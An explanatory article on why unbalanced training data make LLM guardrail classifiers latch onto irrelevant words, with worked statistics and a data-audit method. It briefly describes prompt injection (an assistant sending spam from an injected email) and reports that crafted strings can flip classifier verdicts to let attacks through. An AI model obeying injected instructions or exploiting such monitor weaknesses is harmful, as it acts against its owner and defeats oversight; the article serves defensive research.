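# Why unbalanced training data makes guardrail classifiers react to irrelevant words, and how to find those words

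## What guardrail classifiers do and how their training data are assembled

A guardrail classifier labels text as benign or as an attack, so that an application can block the attack, or check it again, before a large language model acts on it. Companies and public bodies put these classifiers in front of chatbots, e-mail assistants and other software built on language models, because the models do not reliably refuse hostile instructions. Some classifiers also check the model's response before it is sent. Most learn from thousands of prompts, each labelled benign or attack. Where those prompts come from strongly affects how the classifier labels new ones.

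### The attacks

A jailbreak gets around a language model's safety training so that the model produces harmful content it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that overrides the task an application's developer gave the model. In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction is inside material the model reads for a user, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. An assistant with permission to send email might follow an instruction in an incoming message and send spam without its owner's approval.

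Researchers define benign prompts and attacks differently. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, count a prompt as benign if it contains no injection, even if it breaks a provider's rules in some other way. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, counts plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract hidden system information as attacks. A request for help getting a gun illegally, with no injection, is therefore benign under *PromptShield*'s definition but an attack under Fomin's. A dataset pooled from sources that disagree in this way will have inconsistent labels.

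### Three designs

The most common design is a small text classifier. A developer takes a compact pretrained model and trains it further on labelled prompts (fine-tuning). The model is very often Microsoft's DeBERTa, which encodes text instead of generating it and has about 184 million parameters in its usual version. Developers choose this design for its speed. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports about 15 milliseconds per prompt for its classifier of the same name, against almost eight seconds for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta's PromptGuard and a classifier from the security company ProtectAI have the same form. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, a toolkit for securing applications in production, whose injection scanner ran on ProtectAI's model.

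A second option is to use a general-purpose language model as a judge, which receives the prompt with written instructions for assessing it and returns a verdict. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge that Singapore's GovTech runs for the country's public service chatbots. The judge must disregard any fictional or academic framing, assign a category and a level of harm, criticise that draft, and then give a verdict with high, medium or low confidence. The team converts the six possible outcomes to scores, so that a high-confidence "safe" becomes 0, a low-confidence "attack" 0.6, and a high-confidence "attack" 1. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as the judge, this takes about a second and a half. Some guardrails are hybrids of the two approaches. Jacob and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter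 Llama model on labelled prompts to make a text classifier the size of a language model.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, meaning the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. Fomin's main probe takes the 4,096 activations at the end of the user's message, in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and passes them to a logistic regression:

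s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w a list of weights fitted on labelled examples, b a constant, and s the score, between 0 and 1. The language model computes h anyway, so running the probe adds almost no computation. But it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a closed model do not have. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, also point out that every new language model needs a new probe.

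### One prompt, from text to verdict

Li and Liu give the example of a user who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. A text classifier handles the question in four steps.

1. A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at each end. InjecGuard has a maximum length of 512 tokens.
2. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and, layer by layer, mixes in information from the other tokens. Attention weights set how much each token contributes.
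3. A final layer outputs one number for "benign" and one for "attack", and a standard function (softmax) converts the pair into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "attack" is the score.
4. The application compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5. If the score is lower, the prompt goes on to the language model unchanged. If it is higher, the classifier has flagged the prompt, and the application typically blocks it and returns a refusal.

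A probe and a judge differ in how they arrive at the score; the comparison with a threshold is the same.

ProtectAI's classifier flagged the question about the warning as an injection. Li and Liu found that it had put extremely high attention on the word "ignore", while InjecGuard spread its attention over the sentence and did not flag it. Attention weights only hint at why a model classified a prompt as it did, but ProtectAI's classification was plainly wrong. Li and Liu use the term over-defence for blocking a harmless prompt because it contains a word common in attacks.

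### Counting the errors

A guardrail classifier can make two errors. It can pass an attack (a missed attack) or flag a benign prompt (a false alarm). Le and colleagues tested their judge on 770 benign prompts from the Singapore chatbots and 159 attacks that they generated by automated red-teaming, in which one language model writes and refines attacks on another system. Their published results at a threshold of 0.5 work out to these counts:

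| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 138 | 21 (missed attacks) | 159 |
| Benign prompts | 30 (false alarms) | 740 | 770 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, here 138 / 159, or 87%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 30 / 770, or 3.9%. Many papers also report precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks (138 / 168, or 82%). Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test set, so the figure does not apply to live traffic where attacks are much rarer.

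On the same prompts, PromptGuard caught only 25 of the attacks and raised 37 false alarms. These results warrant some caution because Le and colleagues both assembled the test set and wrote the judge's instructions. They also included complicated commands from ordinary office work among the benign prompts because such commands resemble attacks.

Both rates move with the threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. To compare classifiers without settling on a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It has a simple interpretation:

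AUROC = P(score of a random attack > score of a random benign prompt)

with ties counting as half. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign prompts score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs, the attack has the higher score in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure covers every threshold at once, including many that no operator would accept, so a good AUROC does not guarantee a useful detection rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

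### Where the labelled examples come from

Li and Liu report that the makers of almost all existing injection classifiers released their models but not their training data. Anyone building a new classifier therefore has to collect examples, and the quickest way is to combine whole public datasets, giving every example in many of them the same label.

The attacks come largely from hacking contests and red-teaming collections. HackAPrompt holds the entries to a public competition with ten challenges, and Mosscap holds attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot. The benign text tends to come from instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which are collections of everyday tasks for training language models. Some of it comes from e-mail archives, mainly the Enron corpus. Fomin's benchmark pools 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. Six contain only attacks and five contain only benign text.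 The training set for the detector *SALLIE* (2026), which covers images as well as text, similarly combines about 20,000 malicious examples from public attack benchmarks with about 45,000 benign ones that include instruction data and questions about pictures.

InjecGuard is a good case to look at closely, because Li and Liu published the count for every source. Their training set has 61,089 benign and 15,666 injection samples, nearly all from 20 open datasets. Grouping the sources by the labels they supply gives the following picture (the itemised benign counts add up to 20 fewer than the stated total):

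| Source | Benign | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets that supply only benign text | 41,120 | 0 |
| Six datasets that supply only attacks | 0 | 6,488 |
| Six datasets that supply both | 19,187 | 8,743 |
| Samples written by GPT-4o-mini | 762 | 435 |

For 63% of the samples from open datasets, the name of the dataset is enough to determine the label. One contest, HackAPrompt, accounts for 5,000 of the attacks, almost a third. Li and Liu noticed that formats attackers often exploit, such as CSV files, were rare in the collected data, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 injection attacks in 17 formats. The 762 generated benign samples are part of their remedy for over-defence.

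Each source also has its own style, which is incidental and has little to do with harm. Le and colleagues observe that contest entries are written to win a puzzle, for instance by making the model print a set phrase, whereas a real attacker would want data or money. They also find that popular attack collections repeat a few old templates, and that the benign examples beside them are often greetings or short factual questions. Formatting differs between sources too. In Fomin's benchmark, every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt about a password, and every prompt from LLMail, a Microsoft e-mail injection contest, has the same subject and body layout.

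Some training sets are built in ways that leave fewer irrelevant differences between attacks and benign text. Jacob and colleagues made many of their attacks by inserting instructions into tasks from Alpaca and also used Alpaca tasks as benign examples, so similar subject matter appears under both labels. But their training data still include HackAPrompt only as attacks and the chat collection UltraChat only as benign text.

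### Two kinds of imbalance

Class imbalance means that one label has many more training examples than the other. InjecGuard's training set is imbalanced, with 3.9 benign samples for every injection. Fomin's benchmark is close to even, at 47% malicious, and so is the training set of Jacob and colleagues, with roughly 10,000 examples of each label.

Token–label imbalance exists when the share of attacks that contain a particular word or string differs greatly from the share of benign prompts that contain it, whatever the sizes of the two classes. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 attacks and 10,000 benign prompts, a word might occur in 2,000 of the attacks and 20 of the benign prompts. The word would be 100 times as frequent among attacks, and 99% of the prompts containing it would be labeled as attacks, even though the classes are the same size. If the dataset instead had 15,000 attacks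 and 60,000 benign prompts, and a word occurred in 1% of each, 20% of the prompts containing the word would be attacks. That is the same share as in the whole dataset, so the word would be no evidence either way, despite the difference in class sizes.

Repeating or reweighting examples, the usual remedy for class imbalance, does not correct token–label imbalance. If a developer counts every attack four times, or gives it four times the weight, the share of attacks that contain a given word does not change. Adding new examples can worsen the imbalance if they all have the same label. For example, adding a batch of CSV files that contains only attacks links the CSV format to the attack label.

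Token–label imbalance appears to be widespread in public data. Wu and Wei found that in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to tell the labels apart, and on some of them a probe came close to its best possible score after only 32 labelled examples. A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating frequent words as evidence of an attack, but this can mislead it on other prompts. In *EchoGram*, a post from the security company HiddenLayer, Schulz and Yeung (2025) reported that strings spread unevenly in training data could flip the verdicts of both text classifiers and judges, letting attacks through and flagging harmless prompts.

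## How uneven data turn a harmless word into evidence

A classifier that does nothing but count words is enough to show how this happens. Naive Bayes, one of the oldest methods for sorting text, measures how often each word occurs under each label and adds up the results. For a prompt with the words w₁, w₂ and so on:

log-odds of attack = log [P(attack) / P(benign)] + Σ [log P(wᵢ | attack) − log P(wᵢ | benign)]

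P(w | attack) is the share of training attacks that contain the word w, and P(w | benign) is the same share among benign prompts. The first term depends only on the sizes of the two classes. Each word then adds its own amount regardless of what the prompt asks for. This amount is positive if the word is more common in attacks and negative if it is more common in benign prompts. (Some versions also count absent words, which usually contribute very little.) A total of zero corresponds to a score of 0.5. The method is called naive because it treats words as independent of each other once the label is known.

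### One word in 75,000 prompts

A hypothetical training set contains 15,000 attacks and 60,000 benign prompts, close to the proportions in Li and Liu's data. One word occurs in 300 of the attacks and 30 of the benign prompts.

- The word is in 2% of attacks and 0.05% of benign prompts, a likelihood ratio of 40. The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.69, so this is what the word adds.
- The class sizes contribute log (15,000 / 60,000), or −1.39.
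- The sum is 2.30, which means odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 300 of the 330 prompts with the word are attacks.

Suppose a harmless question contains the word, and the rest of its wording is slightly more typical of benign text and contributes −1.5. The total is 0.80 and the score is 0.69, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags the question. Without the word, the score would be 0.05.

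Balancing the classes makes this worse. If the developer gives every attack four times the weight, the word still adds 3.69 to the log-odds, but the class-size term rises from −1.39 to zero. The probability of an attack given the word rises to 97.6%, and the score of the harmless question rises to 0.90. Discarding 45,000 benign prompts at random has the same effect on average. In naive Bayes, balancing adds 1.39 to the log-odds of every prompt, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold and doesn't change how the prompts rank.

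The word is spuriously correlated with the attack label both before and after balancing, by the definition in *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. Before balancing, 91% of prompts containing the word are attacks, compared with 20% of all prompts. After balancing, the figures are 97.6% and 50%.

Something similar happens in a real guardrail. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, an openly available guardrail model, on 1,350 ordinary chat prompts and 450 harmful requests, which they repeated to balance the two groups. They then reset the threshold so that the model flagged 1% of a large pool of ordinary prompts. On a test set of 250 harmless prompts that contain a word associated with harm, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, the original model had flagged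 0.4% (one prompt). The fine-tuned model flagged 13.7% (about 34). A general drift towards flagging cannot explain the rise, because the researchers had reset the threshold. They attribute it to the absence of such words from the harmless training prompts.

Style can have the same effect as vocabulary. In another run, the researchers replaced each harmful request with three versions, from indirect to blunt, and left the harmless prompts unchanged. The model then flagged 16.1% of indirectly worded harmless prompts, up from 0.6% before any fine-tuning.

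*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained naive Bayes classifiers using only single words and short runs of words. Each classifier was trained on one benign dataset and one malicious dataset, with a fifth of the prompts held out for testing. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. Probes scored above 98% on the same kind of test. Similar accuracy does not prove that the probes relied on the same words. But if counting words can score nearly as well, a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a classifier has learned anything about harm.

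### Why training keeps the shortcut

Guardrail classifiers are rarely naive Bayes models, but ordinary training has a similar effect on them. It adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. In a logistic regression, such as Fomin's main probe, each example that contains a word changes that word's weight in proportion to the gap between the model's score and the example's label.

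In the example of the invented word, suppose every prompt starts with a score of 0.5. Each of the 300 attacks pushes the word's weight up by 0.5 and each of the 30 benign prompts pushes it down by 0.5, for a net upward push of 135. As the weight rises, the attacks push less and the benign prompts push more. If the model has no other information, the pushes cancel at a score of 0.91, because 300 × 0.09 and 30 × 0.91 are both about 27. A word that merely accompanies harm would get the same weight as a word that makes a prompt harmful if both appeared in the same number of attacks and the same number of benign prompts.

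A real model can also use other features. If one of them already accounts for the 300 attacks, little error remains and the word gains little weight. The word's weight therefore depends on which features the model learns first and how much error they leave. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), which examines what defence training does to language-model agents, applies this to prompt injection. Phrases for overriding instructions are common in the attack samples, but few benign samples contain similar words. Injected instructions also tend to come at the end of the input, and security-related tasks are overrepresented in attack data, so position and topic can become shortcuts too.

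Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) state the condition formally in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, where they argue that a model can minimise its training error by relying on a surface feature when that feature carries much more information about the label than the prompt's intent does. Taken literally, this cannot hold in correctly labelled data, because intent determines the label and no other feature can carry more information. The claim makes better sense if it refers to the information a model can easily extract.

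In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They generated data with two features, one that matched the label 90% of the time and another that was less reliable but much stronger in the input. Linear models weighed the two almost as an optimal classifier would. Adding a single nonlinear layer made networks rely too heavily on the more available feature, and deeper networks did so more.

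These results came from artificial data and images. In text, though, the presence of a word is about as available as a feature can be, while intent depends on how the words combine. The naive Bayes weight of 3.69 might therefore understate how much a deep classifier relies on the word.

The underlying tendency, which researchers call simplicity bias, is that standard training tends to settle on simple functions when more complicated ones would fit the data equally well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this bias can be extreme. In one test, each picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, so either half predicted the label well. The trained network did no better than guessing when they shuffled the digits between pictures, but shuffling the vehicles didn't affect its performance. On some of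 their synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the others.

### Whether more data would dislodge it

If a shortcut is cheap but imperfect, a larger training set might eventually make a better rule worthwhile. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a calculation. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible:

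total cost = L + N × D

L is the cost of describing the rule itself, N the number of training examples, and D the average extra cost per example of the rule's poor predictions. A shortcut has a low L and a higher D. The better rule becomes cheaper overall once

N > (L_rule − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_rule)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule about intent takes 20,000 more bits to describe than a list of suspicious words. If the rule saves 0.1 bits per prompt in encoding the training labels, a learner that minimizes total description length switches to it at 200,000 prompts. If exceptions to the word list are so rare that the rule saves only 0.01 bits per prompt, the switch takes two million prompts. If the word list predicts the training labels as well as intent does, the rule saves nothing, and no amount of similar data will cause the switch.

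Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where colour was the shortcut and shape the real rule. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, though the networks switched gradually. They also suggest that pretraining makes complicated rules easier to learn. This would help guardrail classifiers, nearly all of which start from a pretrained language model.

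A pretrained model can still have this problem, however. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, on Amazon reviews filtered so that "book" appeared only in positive reviews and "movie" only in negative ones. Before fine-tuning, the words that the model represented most similarly to "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", and "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable". The word "film", which the researchers had not tied to either label, hardly changed by their measure.

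They saw the same thing with "people" in a set of online comments that they had balanced between toxic and non-toxic. After fine-tuning, its neighbours were insults. In effect, the model had begun to treat a neutral word as if it expressed toxicity. They had arranged the data so that the word always came with the same label. Most words in guardrail data would show a weaker association, but they report that their main findings also hold for weaker ones.

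### What class imbalance adds

This can happen even when the classes are the same size. Having few examples of one label adds a separate problem, because coincidental patterns can remain in a small sample. Guardrail data can be very lopsided. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that only 3.6% of the prompt-response pairs in its training data are harmful, and that plain fine-tuning did not work well.

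Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, explain the coincidences with a simple model. Suppose there are n examples in the minority class, and an irrelevant yes/no feature that is equally likely to take either value in any example. The chance that all n have "yes" is (1/2)ⁿ, and the chance that all have "no" is the same. The feature therefore takes one value throughout the minority class with probability

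2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n)

If an irrelevant feature occurs in half of all texts, the probability that it is present in every attack example or absent from every one is 100% with one example, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. But a text has many irrelevant features. If there were 10,000 independent ones like this, about 20 would be present in all ten attacks or absent from all ten by chance.

The probability that an evenly split feature is uniform across 15,000 attacks by chance is effectively zero. Chance matters more in small groups within the attack class. Li and Liu's 435 generated attacks cover 17 formats, or about 26 per format. An evenly split feature would almost never be uniform across 26 examples either, but most words are far from evenly split. A word that occurs in a tenth of all prompts, whatever their label, has a 6% chance of being missing from all 26, and a word that occurs in a hundredth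 has a 77% chance. These gaps make a word look benign.

Extra majority examples help at first because they expose coincidences. If five attacks all happen to have an irrelevant feature, five benign prompts might all lack it, and the feature would separate the classes perfectly. Among 50 benign prompts, about 25 will have the feature, which shows that it does not reliably indicate an attack.

Adding majority examples soon stops helping much, because the minority class is still small. The standard error of the difference between the feature's two rates is √(0.25/n + 0.25/m), where n is the number of minority examples and m the number of majority examples. With 100 minority examples, it is 7.1 percentage points for 100 majority examples, 5.2 for 1,000, and 5.1 for 3,000. It never falls below 5, however many more the developer adds. Hackstein and Bender also note that severe imbalance disrupts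 training and biases what the model learns towards the majority class. They add that some irrelevant features hardly ever occur in the majority class, so adding majority examples produces few counterexamples.

Their experiments all used images. In one, on medical images, they made the hospital of origin a misleading clue, present in 90% of the minority class and 10% of the majority. With 100 minority images, accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and clue was lowest when the classes were the same size. It rose with a moderate surplus of majority images, then fell when there were 30 majority images for each minority image.

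Their main results also let us compare adding minority examples with adding majority examples. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate into one number out of 100. The classifiers were trained on batches with equal numbers of each class.

| Task | 100 minority, 1,000 majority | 100 minority, 3,000 majority | 200 minority, 2,000 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 77.6 | 81.3 | 85.0 |
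| Male faces | 80.1 | 82.2 | 88.4 |
| Medical images | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.7 |

The last column has 900 fewer images than the middle one but better scores on every task. Hackstein and Bender also argue that giving the minority class more weight improves the decision boundary but does not remove the spurious clue. Nobody has shown that the same numbers would hold for prompts, but the statistical argument does not depend on the kind of data.

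### Rare words

Most distinct words in a large body of text occur only a few times, and these rare words are the most likely to fall under a single label by chance. Suppose a word unrelated to the label appears in five training prompts. If 80% of the data are benign, the chance that all five prompts are benign is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. In balanced data it is 0.5⁵, or 0.03. Among 10,000 such words, about 3,300 would appear only in benign prompts in the unbalanced dataset, compared with about 310 in the balanced one.

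These counts overstate the damage. In data that are 80% benign, a neutral word seen five times would appear in benign prompts four times on average, so five out of five is hardly surprising. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, naive Bayes usually adds one imaginary occurrence of the word to each class. With 15,000 attacks and 60,000 benign prompts, a word seen five times, always in benign prompts, then contributes −0.41 to the log-odds of an attack. With 37,500 of each, it contributes −1.79. The unbalanced dataset has about ten times as many of these words, but each carries less than a quarter of the weight. An audit therefore has to compare a word's counts with the class sizes, rather than just list the words that occur under one label.

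Imbalance also changes the direction of the error. In balanced data, a neutral word seen five times has a 0.03 probability of appearing only in malicious prompts, and the same probability of appearing only in benign ones. In data that are 80% benign, the probability that it appears only in malicious prompts falls to 0.0003. Chance alone will therefore create few trigger words in a mostly benign dataset, but many words that slightly lower a prompt's score, which contribute more to missed attacks than to over-defence. The trigger words that cause most over-defence are likely to come from how people write and collect attacks, as with "ignore".

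A neural network can react even to something it has seen very few times. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this by adding an artificial pattern to training images from one class. Altering a single image among 60,000 could significantly increase the network's reliance on the pattern. An artificial pattern may stand out more than an unusual word in a long prompt, so the result shows that such sensitivity is possible, but not how common it is in text classifiers.

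### Datasets with only one label

A source dataset does the most damage when it contains only attacks or only benign text. Fomin points out that any feature that identifies such a dataset automatically predicts the label.

Suppose a hacking contest supplies 5,000 of the 15,000 attacks in the invented training set, and every entry contains a line of layout found nowhere else. With the imaginary occurrence added to each class, the layout contributes 9.9 to the log-odds, compared with 3.69 for the word in the earlier example. For a harmless prompt with the same layout to avoid being flagged, the rest of its text would have to contribute −8.5 or lower. If half the contest entries had been benign, a prompt with the layout would have been equally likely to be benign or an attack, and the model would have needed other features to reduce its errors on those prompts.

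Even if the telltale line were deleted, the rest of the source's style could still give it away. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, using features derived from a language model's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time, so that information is available for a guardrail classifier to use. Fomin also found that the guardrail classifier performed worse on mixed datasets it had not trained on, so single-label sources are only part of the explanation.

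The size of a source matters too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters. The networks learned the features of large clusters faster, and those features kept more influence over the output after training. Experiments with nonlinear networks on images gave similar results. A word in 2% of attacks is hardly a large cluster, but HackAPrompt might form one because it provides almost a third of the attacks in Li and Liu's training set.

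More data from the same sources could even do harm. In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues added a watermark to their digit images that depended on each image's source. The watermark was hard to learn but highly predictive. Networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, they learned the watermarks and largely stopped using the shape. Subtle marks of origin in pooled prompt datasets might have the same effect, although nobody appears to have tested this on guardrail classifiers.

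### When an uneven shortcut helped

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) seems to point the other way. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right label in training, then tested the models on sequences where it always gave the wrong one. They counted a run as a success if the model got every test sequence right in at least one check during training.

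| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 10 of 30 runs (33%) | 0 of 30 runs |
| 70% of examples | 2 of 30 runs (7%) | 13 of 30 runs (43%) |
| 90% of examples | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs (77%) |

Chou and Hoang attribute the improvement in the larger models to what they call shortcut saturation. When the shortcut works 90% of the time, the model soon learns it. Its errors on the examples where the shortcut works then shrink almost to zero, so those examples stop changing the weights. The examples where the shortcut fails still produce large errors, so they come to dominate training. By the end, their effect on the weights of the two-layer, two-head models was on average 17 times that of the other examples. This seems to lead models with enough capacity to the correct rule, while most of the smaller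 ones keep using the shortcut. When the shortcut works only 50% of the time, it is useless and neither group of examples dominates. Chou and Hoang say their measurements are consistent with this account but do not establish cause.

The 90% is the rate at which the shortcut agrees with the label, not the share of examples in one class, so the result doesn't support using a lopsided mix of attacks and benign prompts. It is relevant to token–label imbalance, because 91% of the prompts containing the word in the worked example are labeled as attacks, which is close to the setting where Chou and Hoang had the most success. This doesn't show that a large classifier will stop relying on the word without intervention.

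There are good reasons to doubt that. Chou and Hoang's shortcut applied to every training example, whereas the word appears in only 330 of 75,000 prompts. They trained their models for 15,000 passes through the data. The researchers who fine-tuned Qwen3Guard made one pass, and afterward their model reacted much more strongly to harm-related words. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of Chou and Hoang's 30 two-layer, two-head runs succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of those later fell back to near the shortcut's level. On one of their four tasks, the best model had only a single layer. They also did not test reweighting or any other repair method, so their result can't be used to rank those methods.

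The role of the exceptions carries over best to guardrails. Shortcut saturation can only help if some training examples contradict the shortcut, as the 30 benign prompts do in the worked example. A single-label dataset contains no such examples. Once a model has learned to recognise the source, its errors on that dataset almost disappear, and nothing in the data pushes it to learn anything else.

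## Auditing the labelled data before training

A developer can find many shortcuts before training anything, simply by counting. What *The Autonomy Tax* calls trigger bias rests on P(attack | w), the probability that a prompt containing the word w is an attack, and the labelled data give that probability directly. The work goes in this order:

1. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
2. Record the source of every example.
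3. Count words and short phrases by label and by source.
4. Rank them by how much their rates differ between the labels.
5. Test whether chance could explain each difference.
6. Have people decide which of the remaining words are irrelevant to harm.

### Duplicates, sources and counts

An audit should start by removing duplicates, because copies make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a word occurs in 20 benign prompts and in 30 near-copies of one attack template from a single source. In the raw counts, 30 of the 50 prompts containing the word are attacks. Keeping only one copy of the template reduces this to 1 of 21. If 20% of the whole dataset is attacks, the word looks suspicious before the duplicates are removed and slightly benign afterward.

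Searching for identical prompts misses copies of a template that differ only by a name or a number. Checking whether prompts share runs of about five consecutive words finds most of these. If two copies have different labels, someone should read them, because their sources may define an attack differently. The developer should also remove the duplicates from the training data. Otherwise, a word in an attack template with 30 copies will still appear in 30 training examples, even if it was counted once in the audit.

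The source of each example matters because pooling datasets can make a phrase more common under one label than the other, even if it is equally common under both in every source. Six of the datasets that Li and Liu pooled for InjecGuard contain both attacks and benign prompts, but in very different proportions. Attacks make up 23% of TaskTracker and 72% of Question Set. A phrase that was equally common in Question Set's attacks and benign prompts, but rare in the other datasets, would look like a sign of an attack in the pooled data.

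Sources that contain only one label have a stronger effect. In an invented example, a mixed source has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, and a word occurs in 5% of each. A hacking contest adds 5,000 attacks, 20% of which contain the word, and an instruction set adds 10,000 benign prompts, none of which contain it. In the combined data, the word occurs in 17.5% of attacks and 0.45% of benign prompts, a ratio of about 38, though the ratio within the mixed source is 1. The word identifies prompts from the contest, which can be seen only by counting each source separately.

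Counting the prompts that contain a word is better than counting its total occurrences, because a prompt that repeats a word 50 times is still one example. The count should also include punctuation and layout marks.

Short phrases need checking as well as single words, because a phrase can predict the label even when the words in it don't. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four tiny reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once under each label, so the word counts look even. Yet every two-word phrase determines the label, and a model that had memorised the phrases would classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

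### Ranking by frequency rank and by log-odds

A large dataset has tens of thousands of distinct words, so the auditor needs a ranking. Li and Liu used a very simple one to choose words for NotInject, their test set of harmless prompts containing trigger words. They listed the words in a benign collection and in an attack collection from most to least frequent, and computed

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

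Here R_b is the word's position in the benign list and R_m its position in the attack list. A word that is 40th in the attack list and 2,000th in the benign list scores 1,960. Li and Liu took the words with the largest differences as candidates.

This takes a few lines of code, but differences in rank are a poor measure of differences in frequency. In most text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. A word that drops from 5th place to 50th is therefore about ten times rarer but scores only 45, while a word that drops from 5,000th to 10,000th is about half as frequent and scores 5,000. That far down the list, one or two extra occurrences can move a word thousands of places. The ranking therefore favours rare words, and it doesn't show which differences are accidental. A word missing from one list has no rank there, so the auditor has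 to invent one.

The log-odds ratio measures the size of the difference better. It is close to the weight that naive Bayes gives a word. If a of the A attacks and b of the B benign prompts contain the word, then

δ = log [(a + k) / (A − a + k)] − log [(b + k) / (B − b + k)]

The constant k is the smoothing, a small imaginary count like the one in naive Bayes.

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared Republican and Democratic speeches on abortion in the US Senate and found that smoothing alone does not stop rare words from dominating. A Republican's odds of using "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants. Subtracting one party's rate from the other's instead put common words like "to" and "the" at the top.

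Their solution was to divide the log-odds ratio by its standard error, the square root of

σ² ≈ 1/(a + k) + 1/(b + k) + 1/(A − a + k) + 1/(B − b + k)

The score, z = δ/σ, is large only if the difference is large compared with the uncertainty in the counts. The top-ranked words by this score reflected how the parties framed the issue. A few very common words still ranked higher than seemed right, and Monroe and colleagues suggest making k proportional to a word's frequency in general text, so that common words need more evidence to rank highly.

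They advise against the usual shortcut of deleting common function words beforehand, which would have removed "her" from their data. The advice also applies to guardrail data, because a classifier can learn from any token.

### Testing against the share of attacks

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) assume that no single word should reveal the label in a task that requires understanding language, because context can always change what a word contributes. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems, and treat any departure from it in a dataset as an artifact.

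The assumption leads to a simple test. If n prompts contain the word and a share p̂ of them are attacks, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p₀ is the share to expect if the word says nothing about the label. Gardner and colleagues work with balanced data, so their p₀ is one half for two labels and one third for three. Guardrail data are often unbalanced. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that their definition extends to independence between word and label, which means setting p₀ to the overall share of attacks.

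Suppose attacks are 20% of the data and a word occurs in 50 prompts, 30 of them attacks. Then p̂ is 0.6 and

z = (0.6 − 0.2) / √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.4 / 0.0566 = 7.1

If p₀ were one half, z would be only 1.4 and an auditor would miss the word. A neutral word found in 5,000 prompts, 1,000 of them attacks, would score −42 and look like a strong sign of benign text.

The cut-off has to allow for the number of words tested. Among 30,000 words with no connection to the label, a test at the 1% level would flag about 300 by chance. Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Here the corrected level is 0.01 / 30,000, or one in three million, which puts the cut-off at a score of about 5.1 in either direction. The word with a score of 7.1 is well above it. Adding 300,000 short phrases to the list would raise the cut-off only to about 5.5.

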